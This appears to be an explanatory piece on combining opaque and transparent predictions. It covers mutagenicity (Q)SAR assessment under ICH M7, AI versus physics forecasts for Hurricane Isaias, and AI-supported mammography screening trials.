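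Reviewers may not clear an impurity just because they see no alert in its structure, or treat an out-of-domain result as negative. They also cannot use a prediction to set aside a valid Ames result. Otherwise they have wide discretion, since M7 describes no specific strategy for expert judgement, as *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* notes. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* reports that the organisers of a 2016 workshop in Tokyo saw too little scientific consensus on the expert judgement process.

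### Two disagreements and how experts resolved them

*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes how eleven Lhasa employees reviewed 20 deliberately difficult compounds. Compound 1 contains a bromine atom and an aromatic amide, which is closely related to the aromatic amines. Derek Nexus predicted that the compound was a mutagen. According to the notes on Derek's alert, enzymes can convert such an amide into an amine and then into a nitrenium ion, which reacts with DNA. Sarah Nexus predicted that the compound was not a mutagen, with a confidence score of 40%. About 70% of Sarah's predictions at that score are correct. By default, Derek's alert would have put the compound in class 3.

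The reviewers found an exception in Derek's notes for aromatic amines, which are not mutagenic in the Ames test if the ring also carries a group that pulls electrons away strongly enough. Compound 1 narrowly missed the exception as written, but its bromine might have a similar effect. Sarah's training data included two close relatives of the amine that compound 1 would turn into, and both had tested negative in several strains of bacteria. The reviewers therefore overturned the alert and assigned class 5, which the negative Ames result confirmed.

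Sarah, the statistical model, was wrong about compound 11. Derek flagged an N-methylol group, which can release formaldehyde, and gave an uncertain warning. Sarah gave a negative prediction with 58% confidence, higher than for compound 1. But none of the training examples contained that group, so the prediction was based on other parts of the molecule. The reviewers therefore dismissed Sarah's prediction and assigned class 3, and the Ames test was positive. A reviewer who saw only the confidence scores, and not the training examples, would have had more reason to trust Sarah on compound 11 than on compound 1.

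Foster and colleagues scored 17 of the 20 compounds, 8 of which were mutagens. A rule that counted any positive prediction as positive was right on 5, wrong on 9 and inconclusive on 3. The experts were right on 11, wrong on 5 and undecided on 1, and they cleared two of the mutagens. The experts did much better than the rule, but the sample was very small, and Foster and colleagues work for the company that sells both programs.

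In a larger set of cases, FDA staff reviewed predictions for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017 and agreed with the programs' combined result 87% of the time. They changed 4.2% of positive predictions to negative, 2.1% of negative predictions to positive, and 61% of indeterminate results to negative. Amberg and colleagues give no Ames results for these impurities, so we don't know how often the experts were right.

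### What the second method adds

In the company data, both programs gave a clear prediction for 10,083 compounds and disagreed on 852 of them, or 8%. At least one program gave no clear prediction for 37% of the full collection, so missing predictions are more common than conflicting ones.

The counts in the earlier table also imply each method's sensitivity and specificity for mutagens.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
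|---|---|---|
| Expert rules alone | 56% | 90% |
| Statistical model alone | 50% | 91% |
| Positive if either is positive | 61% | 87% |

Adding the statistical model to the rules caught about 87 more mutagens and raised about 266 more false alarms, or about three for each additional mutagen caught. The gain is small because the two methods tend to miss the same chemicals. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 0.44 × 0.50 = 22% of the mutagens, but both missed 39%. The overlap is unsurprising, since chemists and statistical programs both learn from published Ames results.

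Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences has run two international challenges to test such programs on unfamiliar chemicals. The first ran from 2014 to 2017, and 12 developers predicted confidential Ames results for 12,140 chemicals. In the opening round, the six rule-based tools averaged 61% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and the ten statistical tools averaged 54% and 79%, so neither kind was clearly better. Eighteen of the 672 strongest mutagens were missed by every tool, and another 26 were found by only one tool.

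Tests on familiar chemicals overstate how well these programs work. Honma and colleagues cite a study in which four tools found 65% to 85% of the mutagens in public data but only 17% to 43% of those in the drug company Roche's own collection. This distribution shift matters because new drugs often have new impurities.

### Deep learning on unfamiliar chemicals

For the second challenge, from 2020 to 2022, the organisers gave 21 teams the earlier results for training and 1,589 new chemicals to predict. Many teams used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. *Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity* (Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2023) reports an average sensitivity of 46.3% and specificity of 87.5%, no better overall than in the first challenge. DeepAmes, a neural network from the FDA's toxicology centre, found 47% of the mutagens. A model that combined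 expert rules with deep learning had the highest sensitivity, 77%, but it gave no clear prediction for about a fifth of the chemicals.

A model can score better by making no prediction for difficult chemicals. Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, re-analysed 109 models from both challenges and found that models tended to score better when they left out more chemicals. After an adjustment for this, the top four were machine-learning models from Uesawa's own university. The best of them took a majority vote of 99 models, each of which combined several algorithms. A version of Derek Nexus, which uses readable rules, came sixth.

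In June 2026, researchers at the company Model Medicines reported better results in *AmesNet* (Umansky, Woods and colleagues, 2026). Their neural network takes three inputs: the molecule, the bacterial strain and whether liver extract is present. On chemicals held out of training, it had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 89%. These figures average results for separate strains and conditions on a different set of chemicals, so they are not directly comparable with the 46% from the second challenge.

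A random forest, a much older technique, found only 40% of the positives on the same test. But the two models tied at 0.51 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for every kind of right and wrong answer and equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. When the researchers gave the random forest the same information about strain and liver extract, its score rose to 0.58, the highest in the study. AmesNet therefore finds more mutagens but also raises more false alarms, and much of the progress seems to come from better inputs rather than a more opaque model. In *From QSAR to deep learning*, a method that classifies each chemical by its nearest tested neighbours was about as accurate as a neural network, and users could see which neighbours decided the result.

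Umansky and colleagues suggest using AmesNet as the statistical method in an M7 assessment, alongside expert rules. They do not disclose the software that prepares AmesNet's molecular data, and a regulator applying the five conditions might well ask what it is.

### Why the scheme works, and which mutagens it misses

M7 handles conflicts well because nobody has to decide which program to trust more. That decision is harder to avoid when no test is available. An Ames test costs more than $10,000, plus the cost of making the chemical, but this is small compared with the cost of developing a drug. A company that doesn't want to pay for the test can keep the impurity below the limit. In the company data, only 32% of the compounds with conflicting predictions were mutagens, so the cautious default is wrong about two times in three. That error usually leads to a test or tighter manufacturing controls,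 whereas the opposite error could expose patients to a carcinogen for years.

The scheme is much weaker when both programs are wrong. Both gave negative predictions for about 646 mutagens in the company data, more than twice the 274 or so on which they disagreed. Some of the 646 may be errors in the Ames test itself, since laboratories reproduce each other's results only about 85% of the time. But after two negative predictions, M7 requires no further inquiry for an impurity of up to 1 milligram a day, a dose more than 600 times the default limit for a mutagen. Running Ames tests on a random sample of impurities that both programs cleared, where chemists can make enough of the substance, would show how common such errors are in practice.

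Aromatic amines are especially hard to predict. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* reports that four commercial tools of both kinds were right 45% to 58% of the time on one company's unpublished compounds of this type. Predictions based on the calculated stability of the DNA-damaging ion were right 69% of the time. In such cases, a second model trained on similar data may add less than one based on the chemical mechanism.

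For some impurities, the Ames test is unreliable. Carboxylic acid halides can test positive when dissolved in the common solvent DMSO, because the two react to form a chemical that damages DNA. The halides break down in water and test negative. N-methylols may kill the bacteria or release too little formaldehyde to register. The traditional four strains miss some other mutagens, such as hydrazines, so the result can depend on which strains are used. M7 also identifies a few groups, including N-nitroso compounds, that may be dangerous even below the default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day, so that limit is not a safe fallback for them.

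Foster and colleagues assigned no class to the three acid halides among their 20 compounds. They suggested relying on the same reactivity that interferes with the Ames test. Acid halides usually react away during manufacturing, and M7 does not require a company to test the finished drug for them if it can show that only a negligible amount remains.

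## Hurricane Isaias: the AI forecast against the physics models

Hurricane forecasters can't test a prediction before people have to decide whether to leave home, whereas a company that doubts a computer's prediction about an impurity can usually order a laboratory test. But forecasters learn within days which predictions were right, so when two models disagree, they already know how each did on hundreds of earlier predictions. In October 2026, physics models had Hurricane Isaias heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models put it farther east. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) moved its official forecast part of the way towards the AI models. Isaias hit Florida, close to where Google DeepMind's model had predicted.

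### Two ways to forecast a hurricane

A physics model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It starts with an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box, based on measurements from satellites, aircraft and other instruments. It then uses equations for the movement of air and heat to calculate what those values will be a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it has covered the next five days or more. The hurricane appears as a whirl in the winds, and larger air currents carry it along. Small errors in the starting estimate grow with time, so weather agencies also run ensembles, sets of forecasts with slightly different starting estimates.

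DeepMind's model also starts from a picture of the current atmosphere, but it uses a neural network instead of solving those equations. The network finds patterns in past weather and thousands of past storms (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). In training, a network of this kind predicts how the weather developed from some past moment, and the computer adjusts its weights to reduce the error. In use, it predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeats the step from that prediction. The model produces many possible tracks for each storm, and the NHC uses their average, which it labels GDMI. Ferran Alet, who works on the model, said in FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross Hurricane Q&A focuses on AI forecasting capabilities* that a forecast takes about a minute, while older models take several hours on a supercomputer.

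Meteorologists cannot trace how the network gets from the current weather to a predicted track. "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong," Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told Meszaros. Few people could follow every line of a physics model either, but its equations are standard science, and a meteorologist can investigate whether a bad track came from a poor measurement or from a process the model represents badly.

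### How the NHC scores and combines forecasts

Every six hours during a storm, the NHC forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind for up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares each forecast with its best estimate of what happened. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the NHC also calculates skill, using a formula that Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, set out:

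skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, a simple model that uses the behavior of past storms and the current storm's motion, but no data on the current state of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, CLIPER5 missed by an average of 191 nautical miles at 48 hours, and the official forecast missed by 49.2. The official forecast's skill was therefore 100 × (191 − 49.2) / 191, or 74%. A forecast as accurate as the baseline has zero skill, and a less accurate one has negative skill.

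Forecasters have long known that an average of several models tends to be more accurate than most of the models in it, because some of their errors cancel out. The simplest consensus is a plain average, but the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its usual bias. Suppose miles are counted eastwards along a coast, and model A forecasts landfall at mile 0 and model B at mile 100. The plain average is mile 50. If A's forecasts have typically been 20 miles too far west, the correction moves A's forecast to mile 20. If B needs no correction and has 70% of the weight, the result is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = mile 76. Anyone with the weights and corrections can check this calculation, even if one of the models is opaque.

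A forecaster makes the official forecast by blending the models, the consensus aids and the previous official track. For Iselle, a weakening Pacific storm in August 2026, the National Hurricane Center set its track between HCCA and the DeepMind average. Forecasters can weight the models differently for each storm, a freedom statisticians don't have after unblinding a trial. Forecasters also commit to a track before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't pick whichever model turned out to be right.

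### DeepMind's record before Isaias

The NHC first used AI models in its operations in 2025. The table shows average Atlantic track errors for that season in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 miles). Every method was scored on the same forecasts.

| Method | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind average (GDMI) | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
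| Official NHC forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| American physics model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| CLIPER5 baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |

Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, and the gap looks small on the skill scale, at 78% against 74% at 48 hours. Measured in distance, though, DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours, a substantial gain over a forecast that had beaten every consensus aid at those times. At five days the official forecast was a little better. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage came later, with errors 27% smaller than the official forecast's at four days and 22% smaller at five. Local 10's *AI weather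 models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranked DeepMind first for Atlantic track skill in 2025, the official forecast second and HCCA third.

The model led again in 2026, beating the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Lowry (2026) reports this in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, using figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC. In DeepMind's own tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's average five-day error was 230 kilometres, against 370 for the main European physics ensemble, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).

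The NHC's comparison is strong evidence because outsiders scored the model on storms that did not exist when DeepMind built it. The European Medicines Agency wants this kind of prospective test for opaque models in late-stage trials. But the 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic table come from at most 11 named storms, because the table leaves out the season's first two, when the model was unavailable. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors, so the sample is effectively smaller than 59. Isaias would also be the Atlantic's first hurricane of 2026, so the 2026 results included no Atlantic hurricanes.

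An average distance error can also hide the mistake that matters most. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that DeepMind had the lowest overall error for Erin in August 2025 but mistimed the storm's turn out to sea. A 60-mile error can mean that the forecast has the right path but the wrong timing, or that it has the wrong path, in which case the wrong town may prepare. The models disagreed about both the path and the timing of Isaias.

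### Isaias from 6 to 9 October

On the afternoon of Tuesday 6 October, a tropical depression formed in the southwestern Gulf, about 630 miles from the mouth of the Mississippi River. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) forecast that it would become a hurricane on Thursday and approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. The center issued no coastal alerts. The physics models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models showed a stronger, faster one reaching Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. That evening, Lanza's *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast* (2026) focused on the coast between Biloxi, Mississippi, and Destin, Florida, which covered much of the difference between the models.

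The depression became Tropical Storm Isaias early on Wednesday 7 October. No watches were in effect yet at 4 am Central time, but the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) warned that part of the coast would probably need them later that day.

At 10 am the NHC moved its forecast track east, but the new track was still west of both DeepMind's average and HCCA. According to EconoTimes, the forecasters said they were issuing watches because the forecasts on the eastern side of the range showed a stronger, faster storm. The hurricane watch covered roughly 250 miles of coast, from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026). A watch for life-threatening storm surge extended from the mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown, Florida.

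The storm's expected speed affected the decision because the NHC typically issues a hurricane watch 48 hours before it expects the first tropical-storm-force winds, which make outdoor preparations difficult or dangerous. The watch came about 58 hours before landfall. If the forecasters had expected the storm a day later, as the physics ensembles did, they could have waited until Thursday under the same rule. The AI forecast may therefore have given residents up to a day's extra notice, although the NHC did not say what it would have done without it.

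By 4 pm the winds had risen from 45 to 65 mph, and Lucey (2026), in *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east*, was telling Mississippi viewers about the change of track. At 10 pm the NHC, by then issuing warnings, again gave more weight to DeepMind and HCCA. Half an hour later it upgraded Isaias to a hurricane because an instrument dropped from an aircraft had measured stronger winds.

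The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), written by the forecaster Philippe Papin and issued at 4 am on Thursday 8 October, gave the fullest explanation. It described a ridge of high pressure building westwards from near the Bahamas and a trough deepening over east Texas, which together would turn the storm northeast and then north. The physics models still predicted a track farther west than the AI models did. The official track stayed close to the previous one and still relied on DeepMind and HCCA, because these had been "our best performing track guidance this year".

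Papin's account of the ridge and the trough explains why Isaias would turn north, which both kinds of model predicted, but not why it would come ashore farther east than the physics models showed. The reason given for the more easterly landfall was the past performance of the two aids, which a reader could check against published scores without knowing how DeepMind's network worked.

Papin handled intensity differently. The water was warm, at 30°C, and the air was moist. Winds that changed with height were tilting the storm, but Isaias had been strengthening anyway. Papin therefore forecast another day of significant strengthening, to 110 mph, just below the threshold for a major hurricane. Stronger winds aloft would then probably weaken the storm a little before landfall. The intensity forecast was near the top of the models' range and close to both HCCA and DeepMind, but here aircraft measurements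 and physical reasoning supported the choice.

Isaias came ashore near Destin as a Category 2 hurricane at about 8:30 pm on Friday 9 October, with winds of 105 mph. The first hurricane watch and the later hurricane warning both included Destin.

### How the forecasts compared afterwards

A week later, Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, published preliminary scores from HurriLab, a weather company. They used the fair energy score, which judges a whole ensemble:

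score = average distance from the forecasts to the true position − half the average distance between the forecasts

A lower score is better. If every track in an ensemble puts the storm in the same place, 100 miles from its actual position, the score is 100. If the tracks still miss by 100 miles on average but are 60 miles apart on average, the score is 70, because the spread at least showed users the uncertainty. The "fair" version removes the advantage larger ensembles would otherwise have.

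DeepMind's models had the best scores at every forecast time, followed by the European AI ensemble and then the newer American one. The European and American physics ensembles came last, with track errors more than double the five-year average. They put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's forecast three days ahead was within a few hours of the actual landfall time and closest to the actual position. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the introduction of AI models at the NHC, so he was not a neutral judge of that decision. But the physics models' error was large, and the landfall is on the public record.

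The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the blended official forecast had predicted Isaias's intensity more accurately than DeepMind. He gave no figures, but the claim fits the wider record, in which DeepMind's lead on track has not carried over to intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, their average 48-hour intensity errors were close, at 12.3 knots for DeepMind and 13.1 for the NHC. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was clearly better, with a 72-hour error of 10.5 knots against DeepMind's 12.9. By September 2026, HCCA had the best intensity record of the season.

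DeepMind's success does not carry over to other AI models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an AI model whose track forecasts in 2025 were about as good as DeepMind's. But Lowry reported that its intensity forecasts had essentially negative skill because it greatly underestimated strong storms. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its original size when applied to the 2025 storms. The correction covered only the model's single forecast, not the ensembles, which forecasters find more useful.

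The centre's physics model had the same weakness. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, its average intensity error was 24.3 knots, compared with 22.9 for the simple baseline, a skill of −6%. Both European models cover the whole globe, and coarse global data tend to blur the small core where a hurricane's strongest winds are. So a forecaster could not have avoided the problem by choosing the transparent model over the opaque one, and a model's record on intensity was a more useful guide than its transparency.

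### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The most serious objection to learned models is that they may fail on events more extreme than any in their training data, whereas the equations in a physics model apply to a storm of any strength. Isaias did not test this objection, because Category 2 hurricanes are common in the historical record.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no Category 3 to 5 cyclones worldwide. A third lacked only those in the North Atlantic, and a fourth only those in the western Pacific. They then tested each version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

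The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The versions trained without strong storms in one ocean kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. All the versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so a forecaster who relied on average scores would have had no warning that one of them would fail in the most dangerous storms.

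*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), by a related group of researchers, reports a success of the second kind. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in the training data. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, forecast it eight days ahead, while the Chinese model FuXi predicted the event but underestimated the rain. The paper concludes that GraphCast had learned from comparable storms in other regions, and it found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker storms to a stronger one.

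The broadest comparison, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, tested the European Centre's main physics model against three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, on cases in which heat, cold or wind broke a location's previous record. The physics model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast times, although the AI models match or beat it on many standard tests. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

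One reply is that these are older models, which give a single forecast and are trained to keep average error low. Such training favours cautious predictions, because wrongly forecasting an extreme is penalised heavily. DeepMind's cyclone model produces many scenarios and was trained on storm records as well as general weather data, so it may be less biased towards caution. The 2025 season offers some support, because three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5 and DeepMind's intensity errors still roughly matched the official forecast's. But the historical record also includes Category 5 storms, so the season shows that the model can handle rare storms, not how it would handle an unprecedented one.

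Human forecasters and their tools also struggle with extremes. Official Atlantic forecasts in 2025 underestimated storm intensity at five days by an average of 8.8 knots. Storms strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day on 23 occasions, which was the main reason the NHC missed its 48-hour intensity target. Even so, from 2023 to 2025 its forecasters correctly predicted a larger share of these episodes than the models available to them in real time. This is a reason to keep people and physics models involved when a storm is strengthening quickly, even in years when the AI is more accurate on average.

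### What forecasters gained and lost by blending

The blend lost some accuracy on the location of landfall. In the 4 am discussion on 8 October, the NHC gave forecast positions for the following afternoon and for early Saturday. A straight line between them crosses the coast near Orange Beach, Alabama, at about 9:30 pm on Friday, roughly an hour late and 65 miles west of Destin. The forecasters kept nearly all of the AI's advantage over the physics ensembles on timing, but only part of it on location.

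A miss of 65 miles (57 nautical miles) about 40 hours ahead is ordinary. The circles on the NHC's 2026 maps, which would have contained two-thirds of its recent errors, have a radius of 49 nautical miles at 36 hours and 62 at 48. Destin still had a warning despite the error because the warnings covered a long stretch of coast. The error would have mattered more if officials had to choose one town to evacuate.

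Whether blending improves accuracy on average depends on how often the forecasts go wrong together. Suppose the better of two forecasts has a typical error of 40 miles and the other 50, and neither has a consistent bias. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a plain average has a typical error of about 39 miles. If it is 0.9, the average has an error of about 44 miles, and the forecaster would have done better to use the first forecast alone. Even with the best choice of weights, the weaker forecast adds something only if:

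correlation between the errors < smaller typical error / larger typical error

The 48-hour errors from 2025 put that limit at roughly 0.79 (41.4 / 52.5) for DeepMind and HCCA, and roughly 0.52 for DeepMind and the American physics model. Models that start from similar observations probably share many errors, so the weakest physics models may now deserve little or no weight in track forecasts. The case for including HCCA is stronger, and the blend is clearly worth including in intensity forecasts.

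The agreement between DeepMind and HCCA during Isaias may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. In April 2026, *New Publication* (2026), from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reported that CIRA staff and the NHC were working to add the DeepMind model to HCCA. If they had finished by October, the two aids were not independent, and HCCA was east of the official track partly because DeepMind was. A correction for the physics models' usual bias could also have moved HCCA east, and forecasters who rely on both aids need to know which explanation is right.

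The NHC accepts some loss of accuracy in return for a steadier forecast. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but at first its track jumped around far more from one run to the next. An official track that did the same could lead a county to order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. To avoid this, the NHC moves its forecast part of the way towards a new prediction, then further if the next runs confirm it. This makes the official forecast slower to reach the right track when the new prediction is right from the start, as DeepMind's was for Isaias.

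The partial move was reasonable on the evidence available on 7 October. The AI had the better record on track, but it had led for less than two seasons, and the watches protected people under either forecast. By the end of Isaias, the case for a larger move on track was stronger. The NHC could measure how much larger it should be by separately scoring the forecasts in which DeepMind and the physics models were far apart. Season-wide averages include many forecasts on which the models nearly agree, and those forecasts give little evidence about which model to follow when they disagree.

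## Breast cancer screening and the dispute over accuracy and explanation

The National Hurricane Center scores DeepMind's model by how far its forecasts are from a storm's actual path. Swedish researchers gave another opaque model a more demanding test by measuring what happened to patients when doctors used it. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), they randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. They could count the cancers found, the healthy women called back and the cancers that appeared later, even though the radiologists could not trace how the software reached its scores.

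The results bear on a dispute over whether good performance alone justifies using a model that doctors can't understand. Some philosophers argue that it does. Others, along with some computer scientists, want models whose reasoning doctors can follow, and a few would give up some accuracy to get them.

### How the AI scores changed the reading

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because either may miss a cancer. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy. Radiologists read many mammograms for each cancer they find. In the control group of the MASAI trial, they found about five cancers per 1,000 women.

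Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the trial worked. The software was Transpara 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries to train and test it. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined who read it:

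- With a score of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the mammogram.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read it, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
- The top 1% or so also carried an "extra high risk" flag, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score when they read the images. If it was 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after looking at the images without them. In difficult cases, they could call a consensus meeting, where two radiologists made the decision together. Only radiologists could recall a woman.

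The AI could not recall anyone for further tests, but it determined who got a second reader. About 92% of women in the AI group had only one reader, and if that radiologist missed a cancer, no colleague could catch it. In this respect the opaque method overrode the usual rule of two readers tens of thousands of times, under a protocol that fixed its role in advance.

Lång and colleagues also meant the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when told that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer tumours when told that it was likely. The table covers roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

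| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The count for low scores may be too small, since a single radiologist who expected to find nothing did all the looking.

### Results for more than 100,000 women

MASAI enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her X-ray, so neither she nor the staff who took the images knew her group, but the radiologists did. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers, recalls and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

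The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, and they include cancers that the radiologists overlooked.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
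| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and recalled 83 more women, with only 7 more false alarms. They also did 44% fewer readings. Nearly all of this reduction came from dropping the second reader, so it would not be as large in a programme that already uses one reader per mammogram.

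The result for interval cancers is less clear. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That rules out a 20% rise, so the trial met its aim, but it does not rule out a smaller rise, and the 12% fall could easily be chance (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presented the fall as an effect of the AI. The article also highlighted that interval cancers of aggressive subtypes were 27% lower with AI, at 43 compared with 59. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

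The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but finding more cancers at screening can raise sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the control group 355. Randomisation should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the extra 65 were probably tumours that would not have caused symptoms within two years. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, 82 of them interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77%.

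Early detection of those tumours may still save lives, or lead to treatment that some women never needed. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, but none of the additional ductal in situ cancers were low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because there should be fewer advanced cancers later if the AI found dangerous ones early.

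### When the AI and the radiologists disagree

Radiologists in MASAI were told to recall women with the AI's strongest warning, the extra-high-risk flag, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In the earlier analysis, they recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say to keep false alarms down. The low recall rate supports that conclusion only if most of the other 301 women did not later develop cancer.

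Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, shows these conflicts in more detail. Two radiologists and an AI program from the company Lunit each examined the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports all the figures except those in the last column, which are calculated from the others.

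| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalled | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

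The radiologists recalled women flagged by one colleague at three times the rate of women flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those the AI had flagged. This comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage, because the radiologists recalled only the most suspicious of its cases. Per woman flagged, about twice as many cancers were found after an AI flag, but there were so few cancers that the difference could be due to chance.

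The evidence is much stronger for mammograms that two of the three readers flagged. When the AI and one radiologist flagged a mammogram, at least 9.7% of the women had cancer. When both radiologists flagged it and the AI did not, the figure was 1.4%, even though the consensus group recalled more of those women. A programme that gave the AI's reading the same weight as a radiologist's would have found more cancers per recall.

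This does not mean that radiologists should recall everyone the AI flags. The consensus group cleared 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. Recalling them all would have more than doubled the number of recalls, and it is unknown how many extra cancers this would have found. The researchers planned to count the interval cancers among these women later. They also suggested, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the signs in those images may be "less obvious for a radiologist", so the low recall rate need not mean that radiologists mistrust the AI.

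Humans and AI seem to miss different cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, fourteen radiologists studied 26 cancers that either the AI or the original human readers had missed. The median size was 9 millimetres for the cancers the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those the humans missed. These figures are imprecise with only 26 cases, but the pattern is a reason to use both AI and human readers instead of choosing one.

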